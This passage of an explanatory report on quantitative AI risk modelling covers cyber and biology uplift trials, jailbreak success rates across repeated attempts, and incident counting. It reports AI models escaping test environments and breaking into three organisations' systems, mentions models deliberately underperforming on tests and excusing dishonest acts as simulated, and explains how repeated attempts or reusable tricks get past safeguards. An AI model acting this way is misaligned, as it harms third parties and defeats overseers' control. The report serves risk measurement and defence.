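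The simulation shows uncertainty about the average yearly loss, but not how much losses vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it probably understates heavy-tailed risks, which they would model separately.

### What the cyber study found

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack and measured the harm in dollars. They used two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them). For each scenario, they compared a world without useful AI to one with the best AI of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and to one with an AI that can solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks.

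| Scenario | Attacker level (1 = amateur, 5 = top state) | Estimated risk with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing (fraudulent emails) | 1 | Higher, with the largest increase |
| Data theft using bought passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell | 2 | Higher |
| Flooding servers with traffic | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, small firms | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, large firms | 3 | Lower |
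| Sabotage of small infrastructure | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

Estimated risk rose further when the AI could solve the hardest tasks. AI has improved a great deal since October 2025, so those estimates are probably more relevant now.

No single factor drove the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor, for reasons that the estimators said included limited infrastructure and the risk of being caught. AI helped most with the attack steps of getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage, but this varied between scenarios. The study also paired small and large targets to see whether AI would lead attackers to pursue bigger victims. In the ransomware models, the number of attackers grew for small firms and barely changed for large ones. In the infrastructure models, more attackers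 went after large sites, but successful attacks still grew faster against small ones.

Human experts estimated the uplift in only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part and gave 50 sets of estimates each. For the other eight scenarios, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

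On the scenario that both groups estimated, the AI's probabilities were close to the humans', differing by 6% on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The estimates are multiplied together, so if three factors are each 60% lower, the total is only about a sixteenth as large. In some cases, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the AI's. It isn't clear which group was closer to the truth, but Murray and colleagues accept that the AI-based results may be too low.

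The two decreases in the table are also doubtful. The AI estimators' rationale was that the tools of 2025 could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is plausible. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, and this alone can lower an average. Suppose the baseline estimate is about 10 attempts a year by a group, with a 90% range of 1 to 100. If the distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 27. Keeping the best guess of 10 but narrowing the range to 8–12 lowers the average to about 10, even without any reason to expect fewer attempts.

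The humans also made mistakes. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave an estimate a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The study also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their defences in response, and both assumptions raise the estimates.

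### Checking the model against the world

Risk models of AI catastrophes are as hard to check against outcomes as forecasts are. The 22 experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* did not agree on what standard of proof would be enough, but they suggested partial checks. Analysts can compare one step of a model with a trial that measures the same step. They can also vary each factor to see which ones affect the result, although a model can pass that test and still be wrong.

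Some of SaferAI's predictions can be checked. Murray and colleagues report that one of their models predicts many more ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, enough for security firms to notice. If the increase doesn't appear, something in the model is wrong. An increase would give the model some support, but it will be hard to show whether AI caused it, because AI and criminal tactics both change from month to month.

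Missing scenarios are harder to test for. A model can only add up the scenarios that someone has built, and according to the workshop report, many current methods give lower bounds on risk. SaferAI's selection favours attacks that have happened before. Murray and colleagues defend this for forecasts of the next 12 months, when entirely new kinds of attack are likely to be a small share. Analysts can add a "leak" term to a tree to cover unlisted scenarios, as Kaplan and Garrick do with their "other" category. SaferAI sets this term to zero for simplicity. In the hospital's fault tree, a leak of 1 in 10,000 recommendations would add 100 wrong doses a year to the 15 that the tree explains.

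The link from benchmark to risk is weak as well. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people, yet phishing showed the largest increase in risk with the AI of 2025. The estimators had to infer skill at writing persuasive emails from skill at hacking puzzles. Their inference may be correct, but the number then depends more on their general knowledge of AI than on the benchmark. According to the workshop report, analysts rely on expert judgement partly to make up for tests that don't measure a risk model's inputs, and better tests would reduce that reliance.

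### When safeguards fail together

Dependence between steps can distort an estimate more than any of these problems. Suppose an AI company has five safeguards against misuse, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 attempts (0.1⁵). But if a shared cause disables all five in 1% of attempts, the joint failure rate is about one in 100, a thousand times higher. This could happen if the safeguards are filters built on the same language model and a disguised wording fools them all. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the dependence, because each would still fail about 10% of the time.

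Nuclear engineers learned from an accident that several safety systems can fail from a shared cause. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire disabled one reactor's emergency core cooling systems because cables for supposedly separate systems ran close together.

In AI misuse, the attacker's steps can also depend on one another. An AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If three steps each succeed half the time, an attack succeeds in 12.5% of attempts when the steps are independent, and in 50% when they always succeed or fail together. SaferAI reduces this problem by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed given that the previous one did. Multiplying these answers is correct, provided the experts take the earlier success into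 account.

Murray and colleagues leave other connections out of the model. For example, more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it succeeded more often. They also warn that if testers fail to bring out an AI's full ability, or the AI deliberately underperforms, every estimate that depends on a benchmark will be too low.

Modelling all these links isn't practical either. Five factors have 10 pairs that might be linked, and ten factors have 45. According to the workshop report, most current models treat the factors as independent, which is rarely justified. Adding a few shared causes is probably a better use of effort than adding dozens of correlations that nobody can estimate.

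### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400, 1975) was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex system. Norman Rasmussen's team divided reactor accidents into failures of pumps, valves, power supplies and operators, for many of which there were past records. The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

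After critics attacked the study's figures and the way the summary presented them, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978, the group called the methods sound and recommended using them more widely. But it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it found the stated margins of error far too narrow. In January 1979, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable.

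About ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk.

The ranking of causes therefore proved more useful than the total, and the method remained in use longer than either result. In 1988, the Commission asked plant operators to search their own plants for weaknesses that could lead to severe accidents, and most used the same kind of analysis. In 1995, it adopted a policy of using such analysis more widely in regulation.

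AI developers can't assume that their risk models will do as well as the one Rasmussen's team built. That team could count how often similar valves had stuck, but nobody has a comparable record for the steps of an AI-assisted attack.

### How much precision the numbers can bear

Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give too much weight to figures, especially ones that look exact. Workshop participants doubted that more complex models were worthwhile with such sparse data, because each added step requires another guess and makes the result look more scientific.

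The argument for using numbers is that some decisions require them. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. A regulator couldn't enforce a rule that said only "very rarely". Publishing a number also lets critics see where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "serious" may discover that one expects 20% of attacks to succeed and the other 2%.

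Both sides have a point, and which point matters more depends on what the number is for. Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of $30 million a year for the ransomware scenario. The single figure of $23.1 million is below the threshold, but the simulated average of $34 million and much of the range are above it. A developer who reported only the single figure would give false reassurance, even though every step of the calculation was correct.

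Comparisons between safeguards are more reliable, as they are with conditional forecasts. If staff training brought the chance of getting into a network back down from 35% to 25%, it would cut the expected loss by 29%. If better separation between parts of the network cut the chance of spreading from 50% to 40%, it would reduce the expected loss by 20%. Training reduces the loss more whether there are 100 criminal groups or 300. The workshop report makes a similar argument for building several models with different assumptions. Their estimates of total damage may differ widely, but if the same safeguard ranks first in all of them, that is useful evidence.

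Other industries depend less on these estimates. Touzet and colleagues looked at five, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that each combines probabilities with fixed guarantees against outcomes that society won't accept. AI developers can't yet offer strong guarantees of that kind for such opaque models.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers estimate losses from past events, so they have little evidence to use when a kind of disaster has never occurred. The United States faced this problem with terrorism after 2001. Under a federal programme, the Treasury now describes an imaginary attack each year and requires most insurers that sell terrorism cover to estimate what it would cost them.

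The terrorism scenarios that the government gives insurers are specific. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one in which a car bomb scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane explodes over data centres in Virginia while malware shuts down a large cloud provider for up to a week. Carpenter and colleagues want the government to run a similar exercise for AI disasters. They report that at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and that the terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

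*Dark Speculation* gives the idea a mathematical form. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. One team writes detailed scenarios, a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates their probability and cost, and decision-makers combine the results. Repeating the process moves events from the unimagined group into the imagined one. The basic formula for total losses over a period t is a standard one in insurance:

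X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the random number of catastrophes and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected loss per year is the average number of catastrophes a year multiplied by the average loss.

Suppose AI agents have caused two disasters in ten years, at an average cost of $300 million. The expected loss based on history alone is $60 million a year, but using that figure amounts to assigning zero probability to events that have never happened. The underwriters consider two such events, and give one a 1% yearly chance of costing $20 billion and the other a 0.1% yearly chance of costing $200 billion. Each adds $200 million a year, which raises the expected loss to $460 million a year.

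The probabilities are the weak point. In the terrorism exercise, insurers estimate what an attack would cost, so it is a precedent for estimating severity but helps much less with likelihood. A bomb at that exact corner and time has practically no chance of happening, so underwriters would have to decide how wide a class of similar events each scenario represents. Two teams could choose very different classes and reach very different totals. Experience may not resolve this quickly. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that the cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature, and that insurers still lack the data on loss frequency and size that they need to price AI risks.

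Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI disaster could be global and set off other disasters, which would make it much harder to price than a bombing. They reply that insurers already study many of the same consequences in scenarios without AI. This seems right for estimates of severity. If an attack took down a major cloud provider for a week, its customers would lose about as much whether the attacker was a person or an AI agent. The government could therefore start collecting loss estimates for AI scenarios before anyone agrees on how likely those scenarios are.

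## What do tests and trials show about high-impact misuse?

It is harder to say how likely such attacks are, because that depends on people as well as software. An analyst needs to know how many people try to cause serious harm, how often they would succeed without AI, how much AI improves their chances, and how many of them get past its safeguards. In the simplest case, AI helps only those who get past the safeguards and tempts nobody new to try. The expected number of successful attacks a year is then

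N × b × [1 + s(u − 1)],

where N is the number of people who try, b the share who would succeed without AI, u the factor by which AI multiplies that share, and s the share of attackers who get past the safeguards. Suppose 50 people try each year, 2% would succeed unaided, AI triples a person's chances, and half of them get past the safeguards. The expected number of successful attacks is one a year without AI and two with it.

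Each number needs a different kind of evidence:

| Quantity | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People who try (N) | Past attacks, arrests, developers' reports of misuse | Leaves out plots that nobody detected |
| Success without AI (b) | Past attempts, and the groups without AI in trials | Few cases, and volunteers are not attackers |
| Uplift (u) | Randomised trials | Often small, and soon out of date |
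| Getting past safeguards (s) | Attacks by paid or volunteer testers | Usually counts attempts, not attackers |

Criminals attack computer networks often enough that records give at least a rough estimate of N. Biology and chemistry have far fewer cases. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of risky biology research with its Claude models (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*), but cases that one company noticed can't show how many people want to do harm. Trials can't show this either, though they do help estimate b and u.

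### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

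The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did. The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, was 0.24 to 2.62. A true ratio below 1 would mean AI made people less successful. That possibility is one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term, since the word implies an improvement.

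Other results favoured AI. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome would have been if more people had succeeded.

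### What a null result can rule out

The main result, no significant difference, does not show that AI had no effect. It is consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate by three-quarters, or with AI multiplying it by 2.6. It is evidence against a fivefold increase, at least for these tasks and models.

The trial was less informative than its designers had hoped because the work proved so hard. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

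Smaller trials can rule out even less. With ten people in each group, a standard test would detect a rise in the success rate from 10% to 30% only about one time in seven. If none of the ten people with AI succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, which is hardly reassuring for a harm that could kill thousands.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's small trial from November 2026, which tested whether Beam, a new model, helps novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing model, does. Beam's users produced fewer plans that scored above zero, and their best score was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, as the report notes. With so few participants, the trial was unlikely to detect a difference between the models unless one was far more helpful.

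A model's measured effect also depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic compares its models with the internet, which it considers the most easily accessible alternative. Comparing a new model with an existing one shows what its release would add, which is useful when deciding whether to release it. But if five models in a row each help 20% more than the one before, every release looks minor, even though the last model helps about 2.5 times as much as the model that preceded all five.

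### Trials with computer tasks and written plans

Effects are larger when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who worked without AI. The study was only partly randomised, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order. A few participants also found some of the test questions online.

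The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. The novices were therefore not getting the full benefit of the models, and they may benefit more as they get used to using them.

In planning trials, participants write a plan for an attack and experts grade it. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) covers early trials by OpenAI and RAND. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, in which participants had up to two days and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. As of July 2025, the institute did not credit any of the other six developers it assessed with such a trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial, with 527 non-experts and an unreleased Amazon model.

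| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 15 teams | Models of 2023 and the internet alone | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI | 100 people | GPT-4 and the internet alone | At most a mild gain, not significant |
| Anthropic | Groups of 8–10 | Two Claude 4 models and the internet alone | Scores 2.53 and 1.70 times as high |
| Amazon | 527 people | Unreleased model and the internet alone | "Material" uplift for one of four weapon types |

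Anthropic's ratios look impressive, but one or two unusually good plans can move the average of a group of eight a long way.

The Amazon trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some participants planned with the model, some without it, and some first without and then with it, so the team could measure how much the model helped people make a new plan or improve an existing one. The graders didn't know who had used AI. Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for radiological weapons. After Amazon changed the model's training and filters, a repeat test no longer showed that uplift.

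Gupta and colleagues defined "material" uplift strictly. It had to be statistically significant and amount to at least 10% of the grading scale, both for new plans and for improved ones. Setting the rule in advance stops a developer from explaining away an awkward result, but this rule can miss changes that matter. If AI raised a plan's chance of success from 2% to 8%, the six-point gain on a scale from 0 to 100% wouldn't count, even though it would quadruple the expected number of successful attacks. They also published no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how large an effect is still compatible with the three negative results.

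Nobody carries out the plans, so the experts' grades are judgements about what would happen and have the usual weaknesses of such judgements. Even plans written with AI got low grades. For biological weapons, the lowest average estimate of the chance that a plan written with AI would cause mass casualties was 2.6%.

### A trial with penetration testers

In cyber operations, researchers can have people attack a practice network and see how far they get. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in computer systems by breaking into them with the owner's permission. They paired the testers by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network.

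The testers with AI scored 65.95 points on average, against 26.75 for those without, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. All 40 testers got into the outer part of the network. Thirteen of the 20 with AI (65%) went on to find weaknesses in the internal part, compared with three of the 20 without (15%). The risk ratio is 4.3, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 13, ignoring the pairing. The result is clearly positive, but with 40 people the size of the effect is still uncertain by a factor of nearly nine.

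The same AI working alone scored 76 points, more than the average tester with AI, but it never got into the internal network. The highest score, 158, went to a tester without AI. Test scores don't translate directly into damage, and a criminal has to deal with defenders who respond. Still, measured figures could replace some of the expert guesses in the cyber risk models described earlier, such as the chance that an attacker inside a network can spread through it.

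AI also made testers more likely to exceed their permission. Fifteen of the 20 testers with AI probed systems they did not have permission to attack, compared with two of those without AI. This is a risk in ordinary use too, although the test was about misuse.

### Do skill and materials limit attackers more than information?

The gap between the computer tasks and the laboratory trial bears on an old dispute about biological weapons. One side argues that attackers are held back less by a lack of information than by a lack of materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. On this view, even a chatbot that gives better answers than a virologist changes little. Hong and colleagues' main result fits this view, as does their finding that both groups rated YouTube, where novices can watch someone do the work, as more helpful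 than any single AI model. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that even professional researchers get less help from AI in the laboratory than elsewhere. Professionals already have the hands-on skill, so a lack of skill can't fully explain why AI helps less in the laboratory.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio, take the other side in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together very different things. People can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, whereas the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. If a harmful project needed only the basic skills, inexperience would delay an attacker without stopping one. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how often basic skills would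 be enough.

The trial gives this argument some support. Its designers expected growing cells to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices without AI managed it. Far fewer completed the whole core sequence.

A later analysis of the trial's records suggests that bad advice, which the AI models often gave, explains part of the failure. In one task, participants had to make some choices at a computer before the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having got through the first of these choices. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made practical skill look like the bottleneck. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 had gone into their last attempt with choices that could have worked. The success rate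 for the practical part could therefore be 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

The 41% is an upper estimate, because people who chose correctly despite bad advice may have been more careful or more able than the rest, and might have done better at the bench anyway. But given this analysis, the low completion rate among novices is weaker evidence that a lack of practical skill will keep stopping them. In 2025, bad advice and a lack of skill were both obstacles, and better models can remove the bad advice.

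Hong and colleagues split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. They also provided an equipped laboratory and everything the participants needed, so we can learn little from these results about how hard it is to obtain materials. A real attacker would have to obtain them without attracting attention, and no trial has measured how often that fails. People other than AI developers can also intervene at this stage. For example, the biosecurity forecasters mentioned earlier expected the screening of DNA orders to remove part of the added risk.

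### How quickly a trial goes out of date

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. The models it used are now more than a year old. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered participants, and they handle badly worded questions better.

METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives a rough idea of how much trial results can change between one model and a newer one from the same company. Participants spent eight hours trying to make a piece of AI training software run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task had nothing to do with misuse, so the figure doesn't apply directly to it.

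Measured capability doesn't always rise with each new model. In Anthropic's virology planning trials, as *RSP Evaluations* summarises them, plans contained an average of 5.6 critical errors with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the later Opus 4.6, and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The increase with Opus 4.6 may be due to chance or to differences between the participants.

Anthropic has become less confident that its models are below the threshold for helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. In a September 2026 report quoted by WDBO, an American radio station, the company wrote that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold", but that for its current models "the evidence is no longer certain".

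Benchmark scores for new models arrive much faster than trial results, but they are less conclusive. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. Benchmarks were therefore more useful when models still failed them. Researchers might be able to update a trial more quickly by giving each new model the participants' recorded questions and counting its errors. This could show when an old null result no longer applies, though not how people would use better answers.

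### Why one attempt is the wrong unit for a safeguard

Most of these trials measured what a model can do for someone who has its full help. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some of the answers. Testers then look for "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to answer anyway.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures are 2.9% and 6.2%. These rates are useful for comparing models tested with the same attacks.

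A determined attacker won't stop after one refusal, however. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For chemical misuse, this gives:

| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |
| 200 | 94% | Over 99.9% |

The s in the formula at the start of this section is the share of attackers who eventually get through. In that example, an analyst who used 1.4% for s would expect 1.03 successful attacks a year, while one who used 51% would expect 2.01. The first analyst would have understated AI's contribution by a factor of 36.

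The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful, though, and could make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose 2% of attackers know a trick that works 70% of the time, and the other 98% know nothing useful. The average success rate per attempt is again 1.4%, but after 50 attempts each, only about 2% of attackers have succeeded. But attackers also learn from refusals and share what works, so one published trick could let nearly all of them succeed until the developer blocks it.

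Gray Swan's public contests suggest that success is uneven among participants. In total, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% broke a model's safeguards. If every message had the same independent chance of success, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. Yet only 1,179 people, or 26%, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Perhaps most participants sent only a handful of messages, or perhaps a skilled minority found reusable methods. The totals alone can't separate these explanations. The share of people who succeed within 10, 50 or 200 attempts would be more useful for estimating s than the success rate per attempt.

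An attacker would also usually need more than one successful break. If a project required 20 separate answers and each took an average of 71 attempts (1 ÷ 0.014), the attacker would need about 1,400 attempts, which would give the developer many chances to notice and close the account. A trick that worked repeatedly would remove most of that protection, because the attacker would need far fewer attempts.

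Safeguard tests also apply only to the settings in which they are run. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse in some tests where they operated a computer, so a good result in a chat window may not apply to an agent. According to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a large volume of traffic ran without those filters. Attackers can also choose which model to use. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, the share of attempts that broke a model's safeguards ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest. If the easiest model is capable enough for an attacker's purpose, the attacker only has to get past that model's safeguards.

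## What can incident records and usage data say about how often harm occurs?

Safeguard tests measure attempts under conditions that testers choose. Once a system is in use, harm leaves its own records, such as news stories, breach notifications and logs of conversations. To turn these into a rate, an analyst needs a count of harmful events, a denominator and a detection rate. The denominator is the number of uses, users or hours in which such an event could have happened. The detection rate is the share of real events that the records capture. Some recorded events are false alarms, so the full formula is

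rate = C × v / (d × E),

where C is the count, v the share of counted events that are real, d the detection rate and E the denominator.

Suppose a shop's chatbot handles 10 million chats a year, and a monitor flags 200 in which it seems to promise a refund the customer isn't owed. Staff confirm 150 of them. They also plant 100 false promises in test chats, and the monitor catches 30. The estimated rate is 150 / (0.3 × 10 million), or 50 per million chats, compared with 20 per million from the raw count of flags.

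The detection rate is usually the least certain of these numbers. Estimates based on planted cases could be too high if those cases are easier to catch than real ones. Reading unflagged chats would be a fairer check, but with about 350 missed promises among 10 million chats, staff would have to read almost 29,000 chats, on average, to find one.

### Incident databases

Public collections of AI incidents count reported events but don't measure how much AI is used, and nobody knows what share of incidents they capture. The AI Incident Database groups documents about the same event under one incident. For example, one entry on Claude Mythos Preview combines Anthropic's report on the model with news stories about its escape from a test environment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to summarize incidents.

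Counts taken from incident collections depend on how the collections group and date events. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a single entry, dated 1 September, about Claude models breaking into the systems of three organisations between April and July. An analyst could count this as one event in September or three in the spring and summer.

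The larger problem is unrecorded harm. For a harm to enter a collection built on press reports, the victim has to notice it, somebody has to connect it with AI, and a journalist has to write about it. If victims notice 50% of harms, somebody connects 40% of those with AI, and journalists write about 5% of the remainder, the collection captures 1% of all such harms. These chances also vary by type of harm. A fatal crash of a self-driving car will almost certainly make the news, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision.

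A rising count can therefore go with a falling risk per use, as in this invented example:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Harms per million uses | 2 | 1 |
| Actual harms | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Share that reach the database | 1% | 2% |
| Incidents in the database | 20 | 60 |

The number of incidents in the database triples even though each use has become half as risky. Total harm still grows by half, which matters more to a regulator than to someone deciding whether to use the product. Incident databases are better evidence that a kind of harm happens, and of how it comes about, than of how often it happens. That evidence helps analysts choose scenarios for a risk model.

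### OpenAI's estimates from ChatGPT conversations

Companies that run AI services have the usage totals needed to turn counts of harm into rates, which outsiders lack. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of a mental-health emergency or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, and the last column below is based on that figure.

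| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added up because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the share of messages also includes implicit signs, while the share of users covers only explicit ones.

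OpenAI said these estimates were initial and might change materially, and compared the difficulty of making them to that of testing for a rare disease. Suppose 100 of a million messages (0.01%) show real signs of psychosis. A detector that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 90 real messages and about 1,000 harmless ones, so the flagged share will be about 11 times the true share. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for this exactly. But if the analyst believes the false-alarm rate is 0.09% when it is really 0.1%, the corrected estimate will be 0.021%, about twice the true share. OpenAI published neither error rate with its estimates, so readers can't tell how far off they might be.

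Estimating a yearly total from a weekly figure also requires knowing how many people are counted in more than one week. If 560,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly total could range from 560,000, if they are the same people every week, to about 29 million, if they are different people every week.

None of these numbers measures how often ChatGPT causes harm. Many of these people would have been ill anyway, and some may have been helped. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots, and to know what share of replies made things worse. On the second point, OpenAI estimated that an updated model had cut undesirable replies in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems by 65% in real use. It didn't give the starting rate, so the rate might have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

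Test results can't fill the gap, because OpenAI built the tests from cases its models were handling badly. The updated model gave undesirable replies in 8% of test conversations on these problems, but it would be wrong to apply that rate to the 560,000 people and conclude that about 45,000 a week receive such replies. OpenAI warns in its technical addendum that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The definition of a bad reply is also uncertain, since the clinicians who judged replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

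Providers can measure rare behaviour with fewer samples if they sample where it is likely to occur. Suppose 1% of a million tasks involve filling in web forms, and the AI enters made-up data in 2% of those and never elsewhere. The overall rate is 0.02%, so a random sample of 2,000 tasks has a 67% chance of containing no cases. A sample of 2,000 form-filling tasks would contain about 40, and multiplying the 2% by the 1% share gives the overall rate. Anthropic used this kind of weighted sampling to estimate how often, during training, its models excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated. For certain computer and website tasks, the rate fell from 0.65% early in the training of Claude Mythos 5 to 0.14% late in it.

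### Anthropic's search for break-ins

Anthropic's attempt to count its models' break-ins shows how much the result depends on which records someone searches. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic checked its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the finding that the three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed.

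The three incidents amount to one per 47,000 runs, or one affected run per 23,500. With so few incidents, chance alone makes the rate very uncertain. If the incidents are independent, the 95% interval for the incident rate is about one in 228,000 runs to one in 16,000.

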